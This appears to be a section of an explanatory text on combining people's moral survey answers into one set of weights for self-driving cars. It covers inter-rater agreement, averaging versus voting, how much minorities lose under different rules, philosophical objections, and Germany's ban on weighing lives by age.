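People who answer the same moral survey disagree, but a car needs one set of weights. In the Utrecht choice experiment, Gros and colleagues measured the disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed to check whether people who classify the same material classify it alike:

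α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two people who judged the same dilemma gave different answers. D_e is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the answers among the dilemmas. Alpha is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance.

The students' alpha was 0.29. If we ignore the few refusals, D_e was about 0.5, so D_o was about 0.36. This means that two students who faced the same dilemma picked the same option about 64 percent of the time. A 77 to 23 split in every dilemma would produce the same rate of agreement.

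Krippendorff usually advises drawing firm conclusions only from an alpha above 0.80 and tentative ones only from an alpha above 0.67. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that an alpha of 0.29 is well below both, but argue that people hold legitimately different values, so disagreement is not necessarily measurement error. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly treats differences between people as part of what a system should learn. Krippendorff's thresholds come from research in which several people code the same texts and a good codebook should lead them to the same answer, but a moral survey has no such codebook.

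The reply is sound, but alpha alone cannot separate differences in values from careless answers. The kidney studies allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes. In those studies, people who answered the same controversial pair twice gave different answers about a fifth of the time. If the students were equally inconsistent, alpha would be about 0.48 without that inconsistency. Their settled views would still differ in about 26 percent of cases, so most of the disagreement would come from differences in values.

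Alpha also depends on which dilemmas the survey includes. If the Utrecht team had added 30 easy ones on which everybody agreed, alpha would have risen to about 0.65 without anyone changing their mind. The team instead left out the pairs it expected to be easiest.

### Pooled and individual models

The Utrecht team fitted one logit to everyone's answers. This gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because a logit coefficient reflects both how much people care about an attribute and how consistently they choose.

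Suppose there are two groups of equal size. The first gives legality a weight of 0.8 and the victim's age 0.2, and the second does the reverse, so an even-handed compromise is 0.5 each. The first group answers consistently, and its logit coefficients are four times its weights (3.2 for legality and 0.8 for age). The second answers inconsistently, and its coefficients equal its weights (0.2 and 0.8). When two options differ only in legality, 96 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the second choose the more legal one, or 76 percent overall. When the options differ only in age, 69 percent of each group spare the younger person. The pooled coefficients are the log-odds of these overall shares, 1.13 and 0.80, so legality gets about 58 percent of the total weight instead of 50 percent.

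Fitting a separate model to each person and then averaging the raw coefficients makes this worse. The averages are 1.7 and 0.8, so legality gets 68 percent of the weight. Rescaling each person's coefficients to sum to 1 before averaging restores the even split.

Respondents may be steady because they have thought harder, which could justify giving them more influence, or because they follow a simple rule. In the larger kidney study, those who used more features were less consistent. Pooling that gives steady respondents more influence would therefore favour simple rules over careful balancing. The problem extends to language models. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that methods designed to capture diverse preferences generally still assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong or reliable.

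A model of one person's moral preferences needs many answers from that person. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, warns that combined preferences cannot represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate. In simulations for *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, models based on 30 comparisons per voter led to the right group decision 84 percent of the time, rising to 92 percent with 100 comparisons. The Moral Machine visitors in that paper's data made about 14 comparisons each.

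### Averages, classes and votes

The method of combining people's weights matters even if each person's weights are perfect. Suppose 60 percent of a population give legality a weight of 0.8 and age 0.2, while the other 40 percent give them 0.1 and 0.9. The mean weights are 0.52 and 0.48. When one option is better on legality by exactly as much as the other is better on age, a car using these means always takes the more legal option, so the majority wins every such conflict.

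The median weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as the majority's. A car that used them would make the majority's choice in uneven conflicts too.

A mixed logit, in its usual form, would describe these people with a bell curve centred on a legality weight of 0.52, which nobody holds. The curve would also imply that about 15 percent of people give one of the two attributes a negative weight. A latent-class model sorts respondents into a few groups with their own weights, and with enough data it would recover the groups of 60 and 40 percent. The analyst has to choose the number of groups, and a poor choice can split one real group or merge two.

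Gros and colleagues suggest that latent classes could yield several goal functions, one for each moral outlook. Developers of language models have tried something similar. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes proposals to train a separate preference model for each segment of the population, or even for each user. That may suit a chatbot whose answers mainly affect the person who asked. A car's choice also affects pedestrians, who have no say in which function it uses, so the legislator still has to choose one.

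Another approach is to let people's models vote on each case. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built such a system from the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* describes four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
2. A computer estimates each voter's weights from those comparisons.
3. It combines the individual models into a single summary model, by averaging their weights.
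4. When a dilemma arises, the car uses the summary model to work out how people would vote and picks the winner.

The fourth step applies only if the car has no technical solution and the law does not settle the matter. The paper proves that, with this kind of summary model, the option with the highest average score wins under any voting rule that treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. The vote therefore reduces to a weighted sum with averaged weights. The system assumes everyone's answers are equally noisy and averages the raw weights, so people who answer more consistently again get more influence.

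Noothigattu and colleagues compared this shortcut of averaging weights with an estimate of the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten. This supports using the shortcut for the Moral Machine's visitors, but it can fail when a population is split. Suppose option A is 0.3 better on legality and option B is 0.6 better on age. A 60 percent majority prefers A (0.24 to 0.12), and the other 40 percent strongly prefer B (0.54 to 0.03). A would win a vote, but B scores higher under the averaged weights, by 0.29 to 0.16.

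Averaging lets a minority win when it cares much more about a case than the majority does. This requires comparing strength of feeling between people, and making everyone's weights sum to 1 is only a convention for doing so. Voting needs no such comparison, but it ignores strength of feeling. The same conflict arises in training language models. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites a proof that the standard way of training them on pooled human comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank, and that the resulting rankings often go against what most people prefer.

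### How much a minority loses

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study the averaging step with two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same weights. They treat each group's weights as a vector with one coordinate per attribute, and assume the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. The share of choices on which the groups disagree is then the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees. The two groups in the 60/40 example are about 70 degrees apart, so they disagree on 39 percent of choices.

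Feffer and colleagues found that averaging gives the minority less than its proportional share of the disputes, and that the shortfall grows with the angle between the groups' weights. By their method, a minority of 20 percent wins about 16 percent of disputes when the groups are 90 degrees apart, but only 6 percent at 150 degrees. Groups can be more than 90 degrees apart only if they want some attribute to count in opposite directions, such as when one wants to protect passengers and the other pedestrians. If everyone agrees that injuries and offences count against an option and they differ only about how much, the minority wins only slightly less than its proportional share.

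The next table applies several methods to the 60/40 example, under the same assumption about directions. It includes two methods not yet explained, the angular mean and a random draw.

| Method | Weight on legality | Even conflicts the minority wins | All disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 0.52 | 0% | 41% |
| Angular mean | 0.53 | 0% | 40% |
| Median weights | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
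| Majority vote on each case | none | 0% | 0% |
| Random person's weights in each case | 0.80 or 0.10 | 40% | 40% |

When people's weights are averaged, the minority wins slightly more than its share of conflicts, because weights that sum to 1 make its weight vector a little longer than the majority's. If the vectors had equal length, as Feffer and colleagues assume, it would win 39 percent. It wins only uneven conflicts, so it would win almost none if a car met mostly even ones.

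The minority can lose more if people exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that pull the average to exactly what it wants. In the 60/40 example, neither side gains by changing its report once the majority claims to favour the old and the minority claims to favour breaking the law. At this equilibrium, the average equals the majority's true weights. When two groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, no such equilibrium exists.

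These extreme reports require negative weights, which a survey can be designed to exclude. The majority could then report a weight of at most 1 for legality, and the minority a weight of at least 0. The average would be 0.6, and the minority would still win about 28 percent of disputes. In a choice experiment, people would also have to answer many dilemmas falsely and in a coordinated way to exaggerate their weights. The risk is greatest if an organised group uses AI agents to fill in the survey.

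### Remedies for minorities

Feffer and colleagues consider taking the median of people's weights, which gives individuals no reason to lie but lets the majority win every dispute. They also consider adopting the weights of one person drawn at random, which is proportional and also gives no one a reason to lie. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance in major decisions. A single draw for all cars would give the minority either everything or nothing, while a new draw in each emergency would make every car unpredictable. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile deeply opposed values, and they recommend deliberation alongside voting.

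In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose the angular mean, which averages the arrows' directions by finding the direction that minimises the sum of squared angles to everyone's arrow, weighted by each group's share of the population. They prove that a group making up a share α of the population will, in the long run, agree with at least a share α of the resulting comparisons. The ordinary mean has no such guarantee, because a minority directly opposed to the majority would agree with none of them.

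The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because comparisons on which everyone agrees count toward it. In the 60/40 example, the groups agree on 61 percent of choices, so the minority would get its guaranteed 40 percent even if it lost every dispute. The angular mean decides exactly 40 percent of disputes in the minority's favor in this example, but the ordinary mean does about as well.

Baharav and colleagues also tested the methods on three real data sets. The average angle between two voters' weights was 21 degrees in the Moral Machine data, 57 degrees in the kidney data and 62 degrees in data from a food charity. All the methods served the voters almost equally well. Clear differences between the methods appeared only after the team kept just the two features on which voters differed most. In the kidney data, the worst-served voter then got 0.3 times their proportional share under the ordinary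 mean and 3.3 times that share under the angular mean. A survey team should therefore measure the angles between its respondents' weights before choosing between these two means, because the choice matters only if some angles are large.

A different remedy is to let minorities block options. Under one rule in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and the share of options they all prefer to it exceeds one minus the group's share of the population. A group with 40 percent of the population must therefore prefer more than 60 percent of the options to the one it blocks. With ten options it can block its three least-liked, but with two it can block neither, since one better option is just 50 percent. The rule would suit a legislature deciding which of many behaviours to allow, but it would be of little use to a car choosing between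 braking and swerving.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a max-min rule, which fits separate weights for each cluster of people and favours the cluster that does worst. In an even conflict in the 60/40 example, the more legal option scores 0.8 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, while the other scores 0.2 and 0.9. The lowest scores are 0.1 and 0.2, so the rule picks the second option, which the minority prefers. It would do so even if the minority were 1 percent of the population, because it ignores group size. The result therefore depends heavily on which small clusters the analyst recognises.

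No statistical test can choose between these rules. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that population weighting, max-min, random choice and deliberation reflect different moral priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the choice may need public or institutional justification as well as good predictions. For a car, averaging individually rescaled weights is a reasonable default if people differ only in degree. If a latent class analysis finds groups that want opposite things, the legislator should see each group's weights before anyone averages them.

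### Survey answers as moral evidence

Critics also doubt that any combination of survey answers can establish what a car ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, set out the reasoning behind the voting proposal as an argument:

1. People collectively gave an option the most points.
2. The option with the most points is the right thing to do.
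3. Therefore that option is the right thing to do.

The conclusion follows only because of the second premise, which they consider doubtful. Without it, the argument would derive an "ought" from an "is", an error philosophers often call the naturalistic fallacy. As a counterexample, they cite a Pennsylvania constitutional convention that voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

They also reject the broader premise that machines should have the values we observe in people, because most people cheat a little. This objection is stronger against machines that copy behaviour than against surveys, since someone who cheats on their taxes may still say that a machine should not cheat. The Pennsylvania vote is the stronger objection to surveys, because it concerned what people said the rule should be.

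LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to judging how ethical an algorithm is by how closely it matches people's answers to the Moral Machine survey. Such a test uses survey data as a stand-in for moral facts. Philosophers designed dilemmas like the trolley problem to bring out conflicting intuitions and prompt explanations of them, so they have no agreed answers to score a machine against.

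An anti-realist, who thinks there are no objective moral facts, could reply that social acceptance is then the best available measure. LaCroix grants this but considers it beside the point, because many researchers present a measure of opinion as a measure of ethics. The complaint about labels is fair, but it applies less to a survey that uses dilemmas to measure how people trade one attribute off against another, since those dilemmas do not need right answers.

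*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* quotes the suggestion that combining many people's views may be morally better than relying on any individual, because personal mistakes cancel out. If 101 people each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time. Combining answers removes individual errors but not shared ones, and researchers can't tell from the survey alone which kind its answers contain.

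Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. In their view, preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and some values cannot be put on one scale. They would instead align an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected negotiate. For a self-driving car, such standards might resemble the duties of a careful driver.

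This is another reason to prefer the Swedish survey's question, about how every car should behave, to the Korean survey's, about which car people would buy. The point about a single scale is harder to answer, because a finite weight would misrepresent the IDinsight respondents who refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers.

### Three replies to the critics

The most modest reply is that the method only describes opinion. Gros and colleagues say that their function represents the central tendency of their sample, not universal ethical principles. The same three critics accept this in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, where they find no fallacy in merely summarizing a culture's preferences. The reply is adequate for a research paper, but whoever installs the function in a car needs a reason why the car should act on it, and a description of opinion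 doesn't provide one.

A legislature can supply that reason. It could argue that drivers and pedestrians need a common rule, that reasonable people disagree about what it should be, and that an elected body may settle the matter after consulting the public. This argument commits no fallacy, because it has an openly moral premise. It justifies the legislature's authority to make the rule, whether or not the most popular weights are morally correct.

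The Pennsylvania case also limits this reply, because the people who voted there were elected delegates. A fair procedure can produce an unjust rule, so the legislature's authority needs limits, such as equal rights that no majority can vote away. With those limits, this reply is the strongest of the three.

Julian Savulescu and colleagues gave another in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies* (2021), which uses the Moral Machine as its main example. They agree that public preferences should not directly determine policy. They propose a process of deliberation to seek coherence between people's attitudes and competing ethical principles. This process discards preferences that no defensible principle supports and gives public opinion more weight where reasonable people disagree.

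This meets the is-ought objection because the weights then depend partly on ethical principles, not on the survey alone. It also makes any exact weight harder to defend, since two panels could reflect on the same survey and reach different weights. The survey is most useful once the panel has accepted the attributes and disagrees only about their relative weight. Everyone may agree that both injuries and traffic offences should count, but no ethical principle determines whether the harm weight should be 0.7 or 0.8, and the public's average is at least a non-arbitrary starting point.

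### The German rule and excluded attributes

One example of a legal limit comes from Germany, where an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. When an accident is unavoidable, the ninth rule prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

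The commission's rules were only advice, but in 2021 the German parliament put a narrower version into the Road Traffic Act for driverless vehicles in approved areas. If such a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. As worded, this provision covers only choices between lives, while the commission's rule applies to any unavoidable accident.

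Excluding age can reverse a decision. In the example that illustrated the Utrecht coefficients, the car killed a partly responsible person over 80 (−1.40) rather than a child who had run into the road (−1.85, of which −1.30 was for age). Without the age coefficients, the child's death scores −0.55 and the other death still −1.40, so the car kills the child. Many respondents would find this hard to accept, but most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose to treat children and elderly people equally when that was an option. A survey could show respondents such consequences before asking whether they support excluding age.

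How an exclusion affects the other weights depends on when the team removes the attribute. The most reliable method is to keep age in the survey and the model, and delete its weight at the end. The ratios between the other weights in that model then stay the same. But the team also has to decide whether to average people's weights before or after the deletion:

| | Harm | Legality | Age | Harm weight after deleting age and rescaling |
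|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of people | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 40 percent of people | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average of everyone | 0.506 | 0.194 | 0.300 | 0.723 |

If the team averages first and then deletes age, the harm weight is 0.723. If it deletes age from each person's weights, rescales them and then averages, the harm weight is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.74. The decision in the car-and-pavement example changes at a harm weight of about 0.727, so the car brakes in its lane under the first method and mounts the pavement under the second. Averaging first gives less influence to people who cared most about age, because deleting age removes most of their weight. Rescaling each person's weights first gives everybody equal influence over the remaining factors, which seems fairer.

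Leaving age out of the model is worse if the scenarios still show people's ages. Suppose responsibility and age both have a true coefficient of 1.0, and the less responsible person is the younger one in three quarters of the dilemmas and the older one in the rest. A model without age would estimate a responsibility coefficient of about 1.3, because the coefficient would include part of the preference for the young. A car using that model would still partly reflect the forbidden preference.

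The team could also leave age out of the scenarios, but respondents may then imagine an age. The Utrecht description of a fully responsible victim, someone who runs onto the road without looking, could easily bring a child to mind. Stating that everyone in the scenario is 40 years old would prevent this. But the resulting weight on responsibility would then apply to adults, and several sources suggest that people hold children less responsible. A car that is not allowed to consider age has to treat a child who runs into the road like an adult who does the same.

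Age can also affect the result indirectly, through permitted attributes. Accurate injury predictions will show more harm to an 80-year-old than to a 30-year-old from the same impact, so a weight on physical harm would tend to protect the older person. A responsibility attribute based on legal liability would instead protect young children, because under German civil law children under ten are generally not liable for accidents with motor vehicles. The legislator has to say whether the ban covers such indirect effects.

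*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* argues that leaving race out of the Moral Machine was itself an ethical choice. The omission kept out one likely prejudice, but the survey no longer described the culture accurately, and nobody had subjected the remaining preferences to the same ethical scrutiny. The solution is to give reasons for including or excluding each attribute, and to publish those reasons with the weights.

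*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends reporting what a system's designers have ruled out, who made that decision and whether it suppresses some groups' views more than others'. In the 60/40 example, a ban on using age removes 90 percent of what the minority cared about but only 20 percent of what the majority cared about. The ban may still be right, because it is justified by equal treatment of the people in the road, not by how many respondents agree.
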